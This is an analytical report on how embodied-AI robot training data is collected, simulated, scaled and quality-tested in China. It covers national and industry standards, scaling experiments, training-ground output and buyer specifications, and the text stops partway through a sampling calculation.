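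### From recording to delivery

The raw recording of a shift may contain dozens of attempts, pauses while someone puts the cup back, and a few accidents. The usual steps after recording are:

1. **Cleaning.** Software lines up the clocks of the different sensors and removes duplicates and broken recordings.
2. **Cutting.** Software or a person marks where each episode begins and ends, and often splits it into smaller actions such as reaching, gripping, lifting and placing.
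3. **Annotation.** People or AI models describe what happens in each part.
4. **Checking.** Reviewers look for wrong labels and bad movements, and the company masks faces and trade secrets.
5. **Delivery.** The company converts the files into the agreed format and the customer tests them.

Cleaning can expose faults that nobody noticed during recording. Alibaba's Qwen team checked whether the commands in public datasets matched the robot's subsequent movements. In RoboMIND, a widely downloaded dataset from the Beijing centre, 81% of the data from one type of arm failed the check, according to CAICT. An engineer may be able to correct such recordings if the fault is a constant delay, but anyone who trained on them uncorrected risked teaching the robot to pair images with the wrong movements.

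Annotation methods vary. Some training grounds divide the cup task into basic skills, while others write a sentence for each stretch of time. Annotators for Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video led by Meta, used no fixed vocabulary and wrote descriptions such as a right hand picking up a knife. Free text keeps more detail, but two people may describe the same grip in different words, which makes datasets harder to merge. The volume of data is also a problem, and JD.com's data centre can draw on nearly 10,000 annotators at once.

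Companies also disagree about whether to delete failed episodes, such as one in which a cup fell, or keep them with a label. CAICT says that the industry increasingly values failures and now saves the moments before and after them. This is sensible if the failures are labelled correctly, because a policy that copies an unlabelled failure learns to repeat it.

Automation has made delivery quick. In Beijing, a cloud service processes each day's recordings overnight, staff check a small sample, and the customer can have the data the next day, Xia told 胡. Xia also said more than 95% of the data passed one large customer's checks in the first half of 2026. A better test of the data is whether it improves the robot. The company 穹彻智能 links its checked data to training settings and test results, 喻 reports, so that weaknesses in the robot's policy can guide the next round of recording.

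### SJ/T 12250-2026 and other work on collection

China's industry standard for collecting robot training data is SJ/T 12250-2026. Its title translates as a specification for data collection for embodied AI, which indicates that it covers collection in general, not just one method such as teleoperation. Huawei Cloud, which contributed to the standard, gives its number and title but none of its requirements, such as which sensors, movements or records it prescribes.

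CAICT recommends that a training ground define the sensors, the movements collectors should make and the conditions in the scene, because otherwise a policy can learn accidental differences between recordings. If two teams record the same cup task, one always under bright lights and the other under dim ones, the policy may treat the lighting as part of the task. It would be better for a standard to require both teams to write down the lighting than to make them use the same lamps, since varied lighting is useful in training.

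Other bodies are working on narrower standards. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is developing standards for collecting teleoperation data in real settings and for multimodal data, which come from several kinds of sensor. China's AI industry alliance is drafting specifications for teleoperation equipment and for devices that record people.

### How simulation generates episodes

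A simulator needs digital models of the robot and its surroundings, such as a cup and a shelf, with a weight and surface friction for each. A program or a person then moves the virtual arm. At each small step in time, the simulator calculates the forces, moves the objects and draws what the cameras would see. It can shift the cup, change the lighting and run the task again. It also stores the exact position of every object, so nobody has to label positions by hand.

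When NVIDIA announced GR00T N1 in March 2025, it said it had generated 780,000 simulated episodes in 11 hours, equal to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. At CAICT's figure of 275 yuan an hour, teleoperating a robot for 6,500 hours would cost about 1.8 million yuan.

Simulation is particularly useful for events that are rare or dangerous to stage. For example, a company can simulate a shelf collapsing many times without having to replace real shelves. But the simulated scene has to resemble the place where the robot will work. 韦, 费 and colleagues (2026) find in *工业具身智能操作数据的采集、处理与可信共享* that public datasets come mostly from laboratories or simulation and differ systematically from factories in their processes, equipment and safety requirements.

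The line between recorded and generated data is not always clear. Ego2Robot, a system from Alibaba's Qwen team and several research institutions, recovers the path of the hands from first-person video, maps it to a robot arm and draws the arm into the video. A company could count the result as either recorded or generated.

### Why contact, friction and soft objects transfer badly

A simulated robot arm moving through air behaves much like a real one, because engineers can measure the real arm's joints and weight. The simulation is less accurate when the arm touches something.

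Take a gripper holding a cup between two fingers. Friction at each finger can support at most μ*N*, where *N* is the squeezing force and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the surfaces grip. To hold a cup of mass *m* against gravity *g*, the gripper needs:

2μ*N* ≥ *mg*

A filled cup of 0.3 kg weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator sets the friction coefficient μ at 0.5, a squeeze of 2.9 newtons is just enough to hold the cup, and a policy may learn to use 3.5. If the real cup is damp and μ is only 0.3, the squeeze must be 4.9 newtons, so the robot drops the cup even if the simulated images were perfect.

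Developers can vary the friction between simulated episodes so the policy learns a grip that works across the range. This favors a firm grip, which may crush a paper cup. A policy that uses touch sensors could adjust its grip, but the simulator would then have to imitate those sensors too.

Contact is also abrupt. When the cup meets the shelf, the force between them rises from zero to several newtons in a few thousandths of a second. Many simulators soften the collision to keep the calculation stable, or let the objects overlap slightly. A small error in when or where they touch can determine whether the cup stands or tips over.

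Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers for its position alone, and the simulator must also model how it stretches, bends and rubs against itself. Soft objects are also harder for real robots to handle. China's new national standards for humanoid robots set a success rate of 90% for grasping rigid objects with one arm and 85% for objects that deform or break easily, according to Beijing Daily.

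A draft standard from a Shanghai AI technology association, *具身智能机器人仿真技术通用要求* (2025), has clauses on modelling sensors, simulating faults and noise, and moving from simulation to reality. Adding noise in simulation helps a policy tolerate bad sensor readings, but it does not correct errors in the simulated physics, such as a wrong model of how a towel folds.

### GB/Z 220-2026 and platforms that generate data

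Huawei Cloud says GB/Z 220-2026 sets out the functions a platform should have and how they fit together, with requirements for synthesising data, annotating it and validating it in simulation. The document therefore seems to deal mainly with the tools. A platform could have every listed function and still simulate a wet cup with the wrong friction.

The companion document, GB/Z 218.1-2026, covers only real data, so it does not fill this gap. A later part may well cover generated data.

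MIIT has since approved an industry standard on nearly the same subject, according to 钛媒体's *工信部批准《人工智能 关键基础技术 具身智能数据生成系统技术要求》等274项行业标准* (17 November 2026). Its title refers to technical requirements for embodied AI data generation "systems", while the national document's title refers to "platforms". The report does not describe the standard's contents, but the titles suggest considerable overlap. The law probably allows this overlap, because the national document is a guidance document and not a recommended national standard.

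### Can 80% of the data be generated?

Huawei Cloud says that, based on GB/Z 220, 20% of training samples can be collected and 80% generated, which would greatly reduce the need for expensive robot data. The company sells a platform for this work and cites no experiment to support the figure.

The claim is trivially true in one sense, because anyone with 2,000 recorded episodes can generate another 8,000. The important question is whether a robot trained on this mixture works as well as one trained on 10,000 recorded episodes.

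The share of data in storage is also different from its weight in training. Developers who mix the two kinds usually minimise something like:

*L* = α*L*<sub>real</sub> + (1 − α)*L*<sub>sim</sub>

Here *L*<sub>real</sub> and *L*<sub>sim</sub> are the policy's average errors on real and simulated data, and α is the weight on the real data. If training draws episodes at random from the 10,000, α is 0.2. A developer can instead set α to 0.5, so that each real episode is drawn four times as often as each simulated one. Huawei Cloud's figure does not distinguish between these cases.

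Experiments from 2025 support mixing real and synthetic data. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang et al., 2025) reports that adding simulated data when training policies for a robot arm and a humanoid on various tasks improved performance on real robots by an average of 38%, even where the simulation differed noticeably from reality. NVIDIA reported a 40% gain for GR00T N1 from adding synthetic data to real data.

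*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing from Pixels* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examines a single task, in which a robot pushes an object across a flat surface. Simulated data helped most when real data were scarce. Adding more simulated data improved performance until it levelled off, and adding real data raised the level it could reach. The study also found that accurate simulated physics may matter more than realistic simulated images for this kind of task, which is consistent with the example of the wet cup.

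These results are good evidence that a company with few recordings should try simulation. They are weaker evidence for Huawei Cloud's ratio, because they show what happens when developers add simulated data to the real data they have. To test the ratio, developers would need to replace four fifths of the real episodes with simulated ones, then compare the resulting policy with one trained on all the real episodes, using the same task and robot. The levelling-off also suggests that no single ratio suits every task or amount of data.

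Huawei Cloud reports that one customer, the Shanghai humanoid robot innovation centre, used the company's platform to raise its robots' task success rate to 90%. The company does not give the earlier rate, the tasks or the share of the data that was generated, so the improvement could be large or small and may not have come from simulation.

Good results do not require a high share of generated data either. The American company Generalist AI pretrained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of real data, and CAICT reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks that included folding T-shirts and packing phones. Few companies could afford so many recordings, so simulation remains attractive. A mixture with 80% generated data may be enough for handling a rigid cup on a dry shelf, but a developer training a robot to fold towels would be wise to test the mixture on a real robot before cutting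 back on recordings.

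## How much data robots need and where China produces it

A widely quoted estimate is that a general-purpose robot model needs about 10 million hours of real data, at least ten times what exists. It combines a rule for language models with several guesses about robots. Experiments give firmer evidence that more data helps, and that varied data often helps more than repeated recordings of the same scenes. In China, more than 70 training grounds now produce robot data, but many of them record the same few tasks.

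### Where the 10 million hours come from

Stan attributes the estimate to CAICT, but the August 2026 study of training grounds by CAICT and its partners presents it as a forecast by others and cites a post on the blogging site Substack. The calculation assumes that a robot model will need 55 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to reach its "ChatGPT moment". Multiplying that by 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule of thumb for language models, gives 1.1 trillion tokens.

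To convert tokens into hours, the calculation assumes that a robot chooses a movement 8 times a second and that each choice takes about 3 tokens:

8 × 3 × 3,600 = 86,400 tokens an hour

1.1 trillion ÷ 86,400 ≈ 12.7 million hours

A robot that works two hours a day, 300 days a year, supplies 600 hours, so about 21,200 robots would have to work for a year to supply the total, which CAICT rounds to the "ten-million-hour level". The total counts only hours of effective interaction by a working robot, not time spent waiting or resetting the scene.

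The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. GEN-1.5, a robot model described in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), outputs movements 100 times a second. Using 100 instead of 8 in the formula lowers the total to about 1 million hours. But the formula counts tokens regardless of how little new information they hold, and dividing an hour more finely doesn't make a robot learn twelve times as much from it.

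The size of the model matters just as much. The largest version of Xiaomi's robot model has 10.5 billion parameters, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, and would need 2.4 million hours of data under the same rule. By contrast, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a target of 2 trillion tokens and starts from a naive estimate that collecting the data would take tens to hundreds of thousands of years. The figure of 10 million hours is reasonable evidence that robot data are scarce compared with the data for language models, but it is a poor production target.

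CAICT puts the world's usable, high-quality real data at several hundred thousand to a million hours. Stan's lower figure of 100,000 hours is a loose translation. In a blog post, Peike Li cites the investment firm Bessemer's estimate of about 300,000 hours, which fits CAICT's range.

### The largest datasets reported in 2026

The totals below for the two Chinese data producers come from Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), and those for GEN-1 come from CAICT. The totals for Xiaomi's model and *EgoScale*, a project led by NVIDIA, come from their respective papers.

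| Collection | Hours | How recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Maniformer (觅蜂), a subsidiary of AgiBot | Over 1,000,000 | People, without robots |
| GEN-1, Generalist | Over 500,000 | People wearing devices |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | People with hand-held grippers |
| Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | Nearly 30,000 delivered to customers | Robots and devices used by people |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | First-person video of people |

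None of the three largest collections came from robots. According to The Robot Report, Generalist trained the base model of GEN-1 without any robot data. Comparing these hours with the 10 million overstates how far they go toward it, because that figure was calculated for hours from working robots.

Maniformer and Generalist together report about 1.5 million hours of data, which exceeds CAICT's range for the whole world. CAICT may have applied a stricter quality test, or its range may have been out of date when it appeared. CAICT probably knew about Maniformer's collection, since Maniformer contributed to the study.

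Generalist had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. At 10,000 hours a week, it would need almost 19 years to reach 10 million, though the company said collection was speeding up. In the same post, Generalist said robotics is "no longer limited by data". That may be true for a company with its own worldwide network of collectors, but few others have one.

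### What more hours achieve

Researchers usually test the effect of more data by training the same model on larger and larger parts of one dataset. They then measure the validation loss, which is how far the model's predicted movements are from the real ones in recordings kept out of training.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, did this with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. They fitted this curve:

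*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*)

Here *L* is the lowest validation loss and *D* is the amount of video. The formula fits the data almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.9983). The paper defines *D* in hours, but this must be a mistake, because the loss would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula works if *D* is in thousands of hours. The loss is then 0.024 at 1,000 hours and about 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002.

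Even so, the line would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so it has to flatten at some point and can't show what 10 million hours would achieve.

The team also tested the models on a robot with two arms and five-fingered hands. After pretraining on the video, each model learned five tasks from robot demonstrations, 20 for the first task and 100 for each of the others:

- rolling up a T-shirt and putting it in a basket
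- separating one card from a deck and sorting it by colour
- picking up fruit with tongs
- unscrewing a bottle cap
- moving liquid between tubes with a syringe

The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts. For example, picking up the tongs earns 0.4 before the robot has touched any fruit.

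Other groups have found similar curves. *Motus2* (2026) used 2,000 to 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras, and the error again fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) increased the share of its data used from 5% to 100%, and the loss fell by 35.5% on one test set and 40.6% on another. The EgoScale formula gives a drop of about 37% for the same twentyfold increase. The tests differ, so the close match may be partly luck, but the general pattern looks reliable.

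It is less clear how well validation loss predicts what a robot can do. Zheng and colleagues found that it closely tracked their robot scores. An earlier study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), found that validation loss often did not correlate with real performance, and used scores from robot trials instead. The two findings may not conflict, because Zheng and colleagues compared models that differed only in how much video they were trained on. Still, a company deciding whether to buy another 10,000 hours of data should give more weight to robot trials than to a smooth loss curve.

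Robot trials also show that a large general dataset can reduce the data needed for each new task. GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten short tasks after seeing one example of each, and in 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Xiaomi's model averaged 75% on four harder tasks, using an average of less than 10 hours of data per task, against 40% for π0.5. The Xiaomi comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of data because the two models also differ in design.

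### More hours or more variety

The 2024 study on data scaling laws found that recording demonstrations in many places trains robots better than recording the same number in one place. The study used more than 40,000 demonstrations collected with hand-held grippers. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in training, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Policies trained on 1,600 demonstrations, 50 in each of 32 places with a different object in each place, reached about 90% success in places and with objects that were not in the training data.

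That study trained a separate policy for each task. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested general pretraining on AgiBot World, a collection of over a million robot demonstrations. They sampled a tenth of the data in three different ways, pretrained a model on each sample, and then trained each model on the same four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

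| How they chose the tenth | Average score |
|---|---|
| A few settings only | 0.33 |
| The tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| Some episodes from every task | 0.46 |

Each row used the same amount of data, so the gain of 0.13 from the first row to the last came from variety. In a separate comparison, going from 100,000 varied demonstrations to a million raised the score from 0.47 to 0.58, a gain of 0.11. Adding variety raised the score about as much as using ten times the data. In tests with changed objects and surroundings, variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills.

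They also fitted a curve for quantity:

*y* = 1.24*x*<sup>−0.08</sup>

Here *x* is the number of demonstrations and *y* is the distance from a perfect score. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce that distance by only about 17%. Halving it would take several thousand times as many demonstrations, if the curve held that far. This is a strong argument against planning by hours of data alone.

The evidence on variety is mixed. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained policies in simulation and found that adding environments had little effect when the total was held at 50,000 demonstrations, while adding demonstrations improved picking. However, each environment contained several rooms, so even the smallest set may have been varied enough. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) supports the 2024 result for objects. In a rubbish-disposal task, halving the demonstrations made the policy clearly worse when there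 were 4 kinds of object, but made almost no difference when there were 16.

Variety in training data also has limits. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats coping with new situations and acting precisely as largely separate abilities, so recordings from a thousand kitchens may not teach a robot to insert a plug. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) pretrained a model on 4,000 hours of data from hand-held grippers, and its average error on ten unseen tasks fell by 41%. How quickly the model improved depended on the kinds of interaction recorded.

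Some differences between recordings are noise. Two operators may move a cup along the same path at different speeds, which gives the policy conflicting examples. When Shi and colleagues corrected for speed, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, a gain they equate to 2.5 times the pretraining data. This suggests that a standard should control how people perform a movement while leaving the rooms and objects as varied as possible.

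Most of these experiments used one kind of robot or one recording device. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) caution that it remains unclear when adding data from different robots and sensors helps. A world total of 10 million hours would be a mixture of such data.

### China's training grounds

According to an incomplete count by CAICT, China had more than 70 training grounds operating by the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned. They are in 18 provincial-level regions. Most are around Shanghai and the Yangtze River Delta, around Beijing and Tianjin, or in the Pearl River Delta, where the robot industry is also strongest. Newer sites are appearing in smaller cities, which offer cheaper space and factories or warehouses willing to take part.

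According to CAICT, about 86% of the sites include a manufacturing scene, often next to a mock home or shop. Stan describes this figure as the share of sites aimed at industrial manufacturing, but only about 18% of sites specialise in one industry, and more than 60% cover at least three. Moving and sorting goods accounts for nearly 40% of the manufacturing scenes, which makes sense because the tasks are well defined and customers will pay for them. About a quarter of sites include scenes for emergency or other hazardous work.

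Local governments support many of the sites with land, money or favourable rules, and leave a company or innovation centre to run them. Shanghai's Kylin training ground, which opened in January 2025, works this way. Companies such as AgiBot and JD.com built their own sites, mainly to train their robots, though both have released data publicly. In Shenzhen, a subsidiary of the cleaning company Yuhetian set up a site with AgiBot to record jobs such as wiping washbasins and picking up litter.

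A site of several thousand square metres costs tens of millions to over 100 million yuan. Robots are the largest expense, and a hundred humanoids cost tens of millions. CAICT estimates that a site that costs 50 million yuan and produces 100,000 hours of data a year would take more than three years to recover its investment, even if it sold every hour. To recover it in three years, the site would have to earn about 170 yuan per hour of data after running costs.

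Most sites are less than a year old and few have a settled business. Their main customers are the leading Chinese makers of robots and robot models. Some sites also earn money from testing, training courses or shows. The co-founder of a Shenzhen platform company told Xinhua that the next step is "training-as-a-service", in which a site would sell more than recordings. CAICT describes a version in which customers rent the space, robots and computing power and have their models trained there. The founder of a Hangzhou robot firm told Xinhua that data for one application can cost tens of millions of yuan, so this service could suit small companies.

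### How much the sites can produce

Suppose the world has 1 million good hours and needs 10 million. The Beijing centre's figure of three or four usable hours from a collector's shift gives a rough yield for each station, meaning one robot or recording device with one operator. Taking 3.5 hours a day and CAICT's 300-day year:

3.5 × 300 = 1,050 usable hours per station a year

9,000,000 ÷ 1,050 ≈ 8,600 stations for one year

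With three usable hours a day the answer is 10,000 stations, and with four it is 7,500.

China may already have nearly that many robots. CAICT says most sites with published figures have around a hundred, so 70 sites would have about 7,000. If each robot had an operator for one shift a day, they could produce about 7 million usable hours a year. CAICT expects the sites already open to produce on the order of 10 million hours in 2026. If they do produce 10 million, the gap would close in about a year.

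CAICT warns against treating the hours of data a site can collect as hours a developer can train on. A delay at any step between recording and delivery can leave the data unused.

The Beijing centre's figures also make 10 million hours a year from all the sites look optimistic. The centre has more than 150 robots and over 100 devices for recording people, according to Yicai Global. At 1,050 hours each, they could produce about 260,000 usable hours a year, but the centre has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside customers in total. The comparison is imperfect because the centre also records data for its own robots and may have bought much of the equipment recently, but the difference is large. The centre aims to build a dataset of one million hours, which would take its present equipment about four years at the full rate.

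### Repeated tasks and artificial workplaces

CAICT mainly criticizes the sites for copying one another. Sites could use a mock home to record cooking, laundry or helping someone out of a chair, but most keep recording robots that fold clothes or towels and tidy tables. Even a table-tidying dataset may cover only a few tables, objects and arrangements. CAICT suggests harder tasks, such as taking a tangled heap of wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up.

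Data are also hard to share and trade. Companies treat their collection methods as trade secrets, so many build their own sites and repeat work that others have done. Buyers often can't check quality before they pay, sites define the same task differently, and robots differ from one another. A planned industry standard, 2026-0074T-YD, would give training grounds up to five stars based on factors such as their scenes, data and management. The rating could help buyers if it rewards varied and usable data more than floor space or the number of robots.

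AgiBot, Maniformer and the Beijing centre, which all produce such data, contributed to the study. Their involvement gives these criticisms some weight, but it is also a reason to be somewhat sceptical of the forecast of this year's output.

The robot maker Zhang Yufeng complains that copies of shops and factories lack the complexity of real ones. The operators' figures mostly cover hours and numbers of robots, so they don't settle the question. The sites look weaker on the figures that do measure variety. AgiBot's data factory in Shanghai has more than 200 detailed tasks and over 3,000 kinds of object, which is a lot for one building. EgoScale's video covers 6,015 tasks, 43,237 objects and 9,869 scenes, most of them in real homes, shops and workshops. The video can't replace the factory's robot data, but it shows that a single site can hold only a small part of the variety in real settings.

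Zhang's interest is in robots that work for customers, and he may underrate what a mock factory does well. Staff there can make a robot fail at the same shelf fifty times without stopping a production line. The scaling experiments suggest that changing the tables, objects and lighting between shifts could also improve the sites' data without more robots.

The other obvious remedy is to record data in real places. Xinhua reports that in June 2026 the Chinese authorities asked each province to identify at least 20 priority settings for training robots in real scenes. JD.com is already recording residents of Suqian, in Jiangsu province, as they do housework. But CAICT finds that when collection is scattered across many sites, briefly trained recruits misunderstand tasks, move awkwardly and film the same scene repeatedly, so data from a thousand homes can be less varied than the number of homes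 suggests.

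## How the quality of robot data is specified and tested

Most checks on robot data examine the recordings for missing frames, unsynchronized clocks and labels that don't match the images. These checks are quick and find real faults, but a robot may still learn little from a dataset that passes all of them. To measure what a robot can learn from the data, someone has to train a policy on it and test that policy on a robot, which takes much longer.

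### What the two official documents cover

GB/Z 218.1-2026, the national guidance document, covers real data, meaning data recorded in physical surroundings. Huawei Cloud, one of its lead drafters, says it sets requirements and assessment methods for qualities including accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. 章 and 戚 say it also covers the collection, processing, management and use of such data. The industry standard YD/T 6771-2026 sets quality requirements for embodied AI datasets and methods for evaluating them.

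Public accounts of the two documents seem to give no definitions, formulas or pass marks, and those of YD/T 6771 don't list the qualities it measures.

The closest substitute is a 2025 draft from Shanghai's AI industry association, *人形机器人数据集质量评价*, on the quality of humanoid robot datasets. It defines all four qualities that Huawei Cloud names, though it is not a draft of either official document. Its references include GB/T 36344, China's general standard on data quality indicators, which the drafters of GB/Z 218.1 may well have started from too. A later draft from the association cites the text as T/SAIAS 027-2025, so a final version probably exists and may differ from this draft.

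Nearly all of the draft's scores use one formula:

*X* = *A* ÷ *B* × 100

For most tests, *A* is the number of items that meet the requirement and *B* is the number of items in the dataset.

### Completeness

The Shanghai draft defines completeness as the extent to which data elements have the values the data rules require. Evaluators apply the completeness formula separately to files, records, annotations and the mix of sensors.

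If a camera should record 600 frames of a 20-second task in which a robot grips a cup, but drops 12 of them, completeness by frame count is 588 ÷ 600, or 98%. The score is the same whether the camera drops scattered frames or loses 0.4 seconds in a row just as the fingers close on the cup. The second fault is much worse, because the recording then has no images of the grip for the policy to learn from.

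The draft's minimum mix of sensor data is images plus the robot's movements. A dataset for handling paper cups could therefore score 100 without any force readings, unless the evaluators also require them.

Companies can also hide missing values by filling them in. The association's later draft, *具身智能数据评测方法* (2025), includes an invented sample report in which 0.06% of values are missing and the evaluators replace them with zeros. In a column of joint angles, this would make an elbow at 62 degrees appear to jump to 0 and back, though it may be harmless in some other fields.

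### Accuracy

Accuracy is the extent to which data match the true values of the things they describe. The quality draft measures it by the share of metadata (descriptions of the data) that gives the required information, the share of outliers, and the share of corrupted values such as blanks.

None of these tests compares a reading with an independent measurement. If an elbow sensor reads 2 degrees too high throughout a session, the recording may have no outliers or blanks, but every elbow angle in it is wrong. If the gripper is 60 cm from the elbow, its true position is about 2 cm from the position calculated from the data. An outlier can also be a correct reading, such as the jump in force on a gripper when a cup hits a shelf.

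The scoring also has a flaw. For outliers and corrupted values, *A* counts the bad items, so a higher *X* is worse. But the draft combines the tests for each quality by adding up their weighted scores:

*Y* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*X*<sub>*i*</sub>

The draft's formula gives a dataset a higher accuracy score when more of its data is bad. With equal weights, a dataset that scores 90 for metadata and has 1% outliers and 1% corrupted values gets (90 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 31. If outliers and corrupted values each rise to 30%, the score rises to 50. Evaluators can avoid this by first subtracting each percentage from 100, but the formula omits that step.

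### Consistency

The definition of consistency is the extent to which data do not contradict other data used with them. The draft divides it into time, meaning and space, and each has a typical fault:

- **Time:** the camera's clock runs behind the arm's, so each image sits beside an earlier movement.
- **Meaning:** the label says that the robot pushed a handle, but the video shows it pulling.
- **Space:** somebody knocks a camera after calibration, and the cup appears 3 cm from its recorded position.

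Software checks whether timestamps are consistent, and people check semantic and spatial consistency. Each score is the share of data that passes. But the draft sets no tolerance for timestamps, so evaluators have to decide whether a difference of 5 or 50 milliseconds counts as consistent.

The later Shanghai draft uses an AI model that can read both images and text to check meaning. The model awards 1 point if the images and text match completely, 0.5 if they match in part and 0 if they don't match. This would make it practical to check every episode, but the model needs images that show the movement, because a hand about to push a handle can look just like a hand about to pull it. The mislabelled handle in the draft's sample report is this kind of error.

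### Timeliness

Timeliness is how well a dataset reflects current technology and actual needs. The quality draft calls for a dataset to include some data from the last three years and to be updated at least every six months. A dataset recorded entirely with a gripper that its maker has since replaced would be a typical failure, even if every file is intact.

The draft also has a time decay index:

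*TDI* = Σ *w*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>)*R*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ Σ *w*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>), with *w*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

Here *t* is the age of a sample in years, *R* is its relevance to current technology on a scale from 0 to 10, and λ is how fast data lose value, typically 0.1 to 0.3 for industrial robots. According to the draft, a high index means the data are fresh.

The index is a weighted average of relevance, so the age of the data affects it only when older and newer samples differ in relevance. If every sample has a relevance of 9, the index is 9 whether the data is one day or ten years old.

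The suggested relevance scores are also odd. They are the same for homes, shops and factories, and they give taste identification a 7 but object detection a 5. A simple statement of when and with what equipment each episode was recorded would probably help a buyer more.

### Who sets the pass mark

Evaluators sort the result of each of these tests into five levels, and a dataset fit for trade has to reach at least the lowest level on every test. Evaluators choose the cut-offs and weights to suit the intended use, so two teams could give the same dataset different grades. This flexibility makes sense, since a robot that moves boxes can tolerate errors that would make a robot fail at plugging in cables. But buyers can't learn much from a grade unless they know the cut-offs behind it.

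GB/Z 218.1 may be stricter, and Huawei Cloud describes it as a common yardstick for trading and sharing data. The company says that the city of Wuxi is using Huawei Cloud's platform to build a large industrial dataset to the document's quality standard, and that the platform has already connected more than 150,000 hours of data. This example shows that somebody is applying the document, but Huawei Cloud reports no quality scores, so it doesn't show how good the data are.

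### The numbers that buyers ask for

Beijing's economy and information technology bureau collects requests for datasets, some of which set numerical limits. These figures come from its March and June 2026 lists. They are what individual buyers want, and nobody else has to meet them.

| Request | Data wanted | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| March, no. 3 | Recordings from different kinds of robot | At least 30 video frames a second; optical motion-capture error under 1 mm; 2% of data faulty |
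| March, no. 4 | Multimodal interaction data | 99% accuracy |
| March, no. 5 | Dexterous manipulation | At least 30 readings a second from every sensor; synchronisation error of at most 16 milliseconds |
| March, no. 6 | Video of teleoperated arms | Annotation consistency above 95% |
| June, no. 4 | First-person video, hand-held grippers, teleoperation and simulation | 99% annotation accuracy |
| June, no. 6 | Multimodal perception | At least 98.5% annotation accuracy |

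Several of these figures are ambiguous. The third March request presumably allows at most 2% faulty data, but the entry gives only the number. The 99% in the fourth request could refer to labels, sensor readings or both. Consistency above 95% could refer to how often two annotators agree, but they can agree on a wrong label.

Even 99% annotation accuracy depends on what the buyer counts. Suppose each episode of the cup task has four labels, for reaching, gripping, lifting and placing, and 1% of labels are wrong at random. The share of episodes with at least one wrong label is:

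1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 3.9%

At 98.5% accuracy it is 5.9%. If one wrong label makes an episode faulty, a seller could therefore meet the 99% figure and still exceed a 2% limit on faulty episodes. If the buyer counts frames instead, 1% of a 600-frame episode is six frames, which may only mean the annotator marked the start of the grip 0.2 seconds late.

Specialised equipment can meet the 1 mm limit for motion capture. *破题具身智能"数据荒"* (牛, 裴 and colleagues, 2026), a China News Service report, describes a training centre in Beijing run with the motion-capture company Noitom. Its enclosure for fine tasks has more than 20 infrared cameras and is accurate to less than a millimetre. However, the cameras track markers on a glove, which can slip on the hand. A buyer who needs accurate fingertip positions should ask whether the 1 mm limit applies to the fingertips or to the markers.

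### What 16 milliseconds means for a moving hand

A timing error becomes a position error as soon as something moves. For a hand at 0.5 metres a second:

0.5 m/s × 0.016 s = 0.008 m = 8 mm

If a hand is moving at 500 mm a second, an image that is 16 milliseconds out of step with the position reading shows the hand 8 mm from its recorded position. That error is probably tolerable while the hand reaches across a table for a cup. It is far too large for inserting a plug, but people and robots slow down for such work. At 5 mm a second, the position error from the same mistiming is only 0.08 mm.

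Even that error can be too large for factory work. Some precision jobs need an accuracy of 0.05 mm, Xiong Rong, a Zhejiang University professor and chief scientist of the province's humanoid robot innovation centre, said in the Shanghai Securities News article *具身智能规模化落地 渴望"好数据"* (陈 and 操, 2026). To keep the position error caused by timing below this, the hand would have to move at about 3 mm a second or less, or the clocks would have to agree more closely.

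The example also shows why a buyer should consider the limits together. A motion-capture system accurate to 1 mm loses most of its advantage if its clock differs from the camera's by 16 milliseconds. For motion at half a metre a second, the clocks must agree to within 2 milliseconds to keep the timing error to 1 mm.

A camera running at 30 frames a second captures an image every 33.3 milliseconds. If software pairs each image with the nearest reading from another sensor running at the same rate, the two can be up to 16.7 milliseconds apart. A company that relies on this method could narrowly miss a limit of 16 milliseconds, while one that triggers the sensors from a shared clock should meet it easily.

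### How many episodes a buyer has to check

Software can look for missing frames in every episode, but a person has to judge some faults, such as a clumsy grip or a misleading label. The quality draft refers evaluators to GB/T 10111, a national standard on random sampling, for choosing which data to inspect by hand, but the buyer has to decide how many episodes to check.

Suppose a buyer wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the episodes in a large batch are faulty. If exactly 2% were faulty, each random episode would have a 98% chance of being sound. The chance of finding no fault in *n* episodes would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, and the buyer needs this to be at most 5%:

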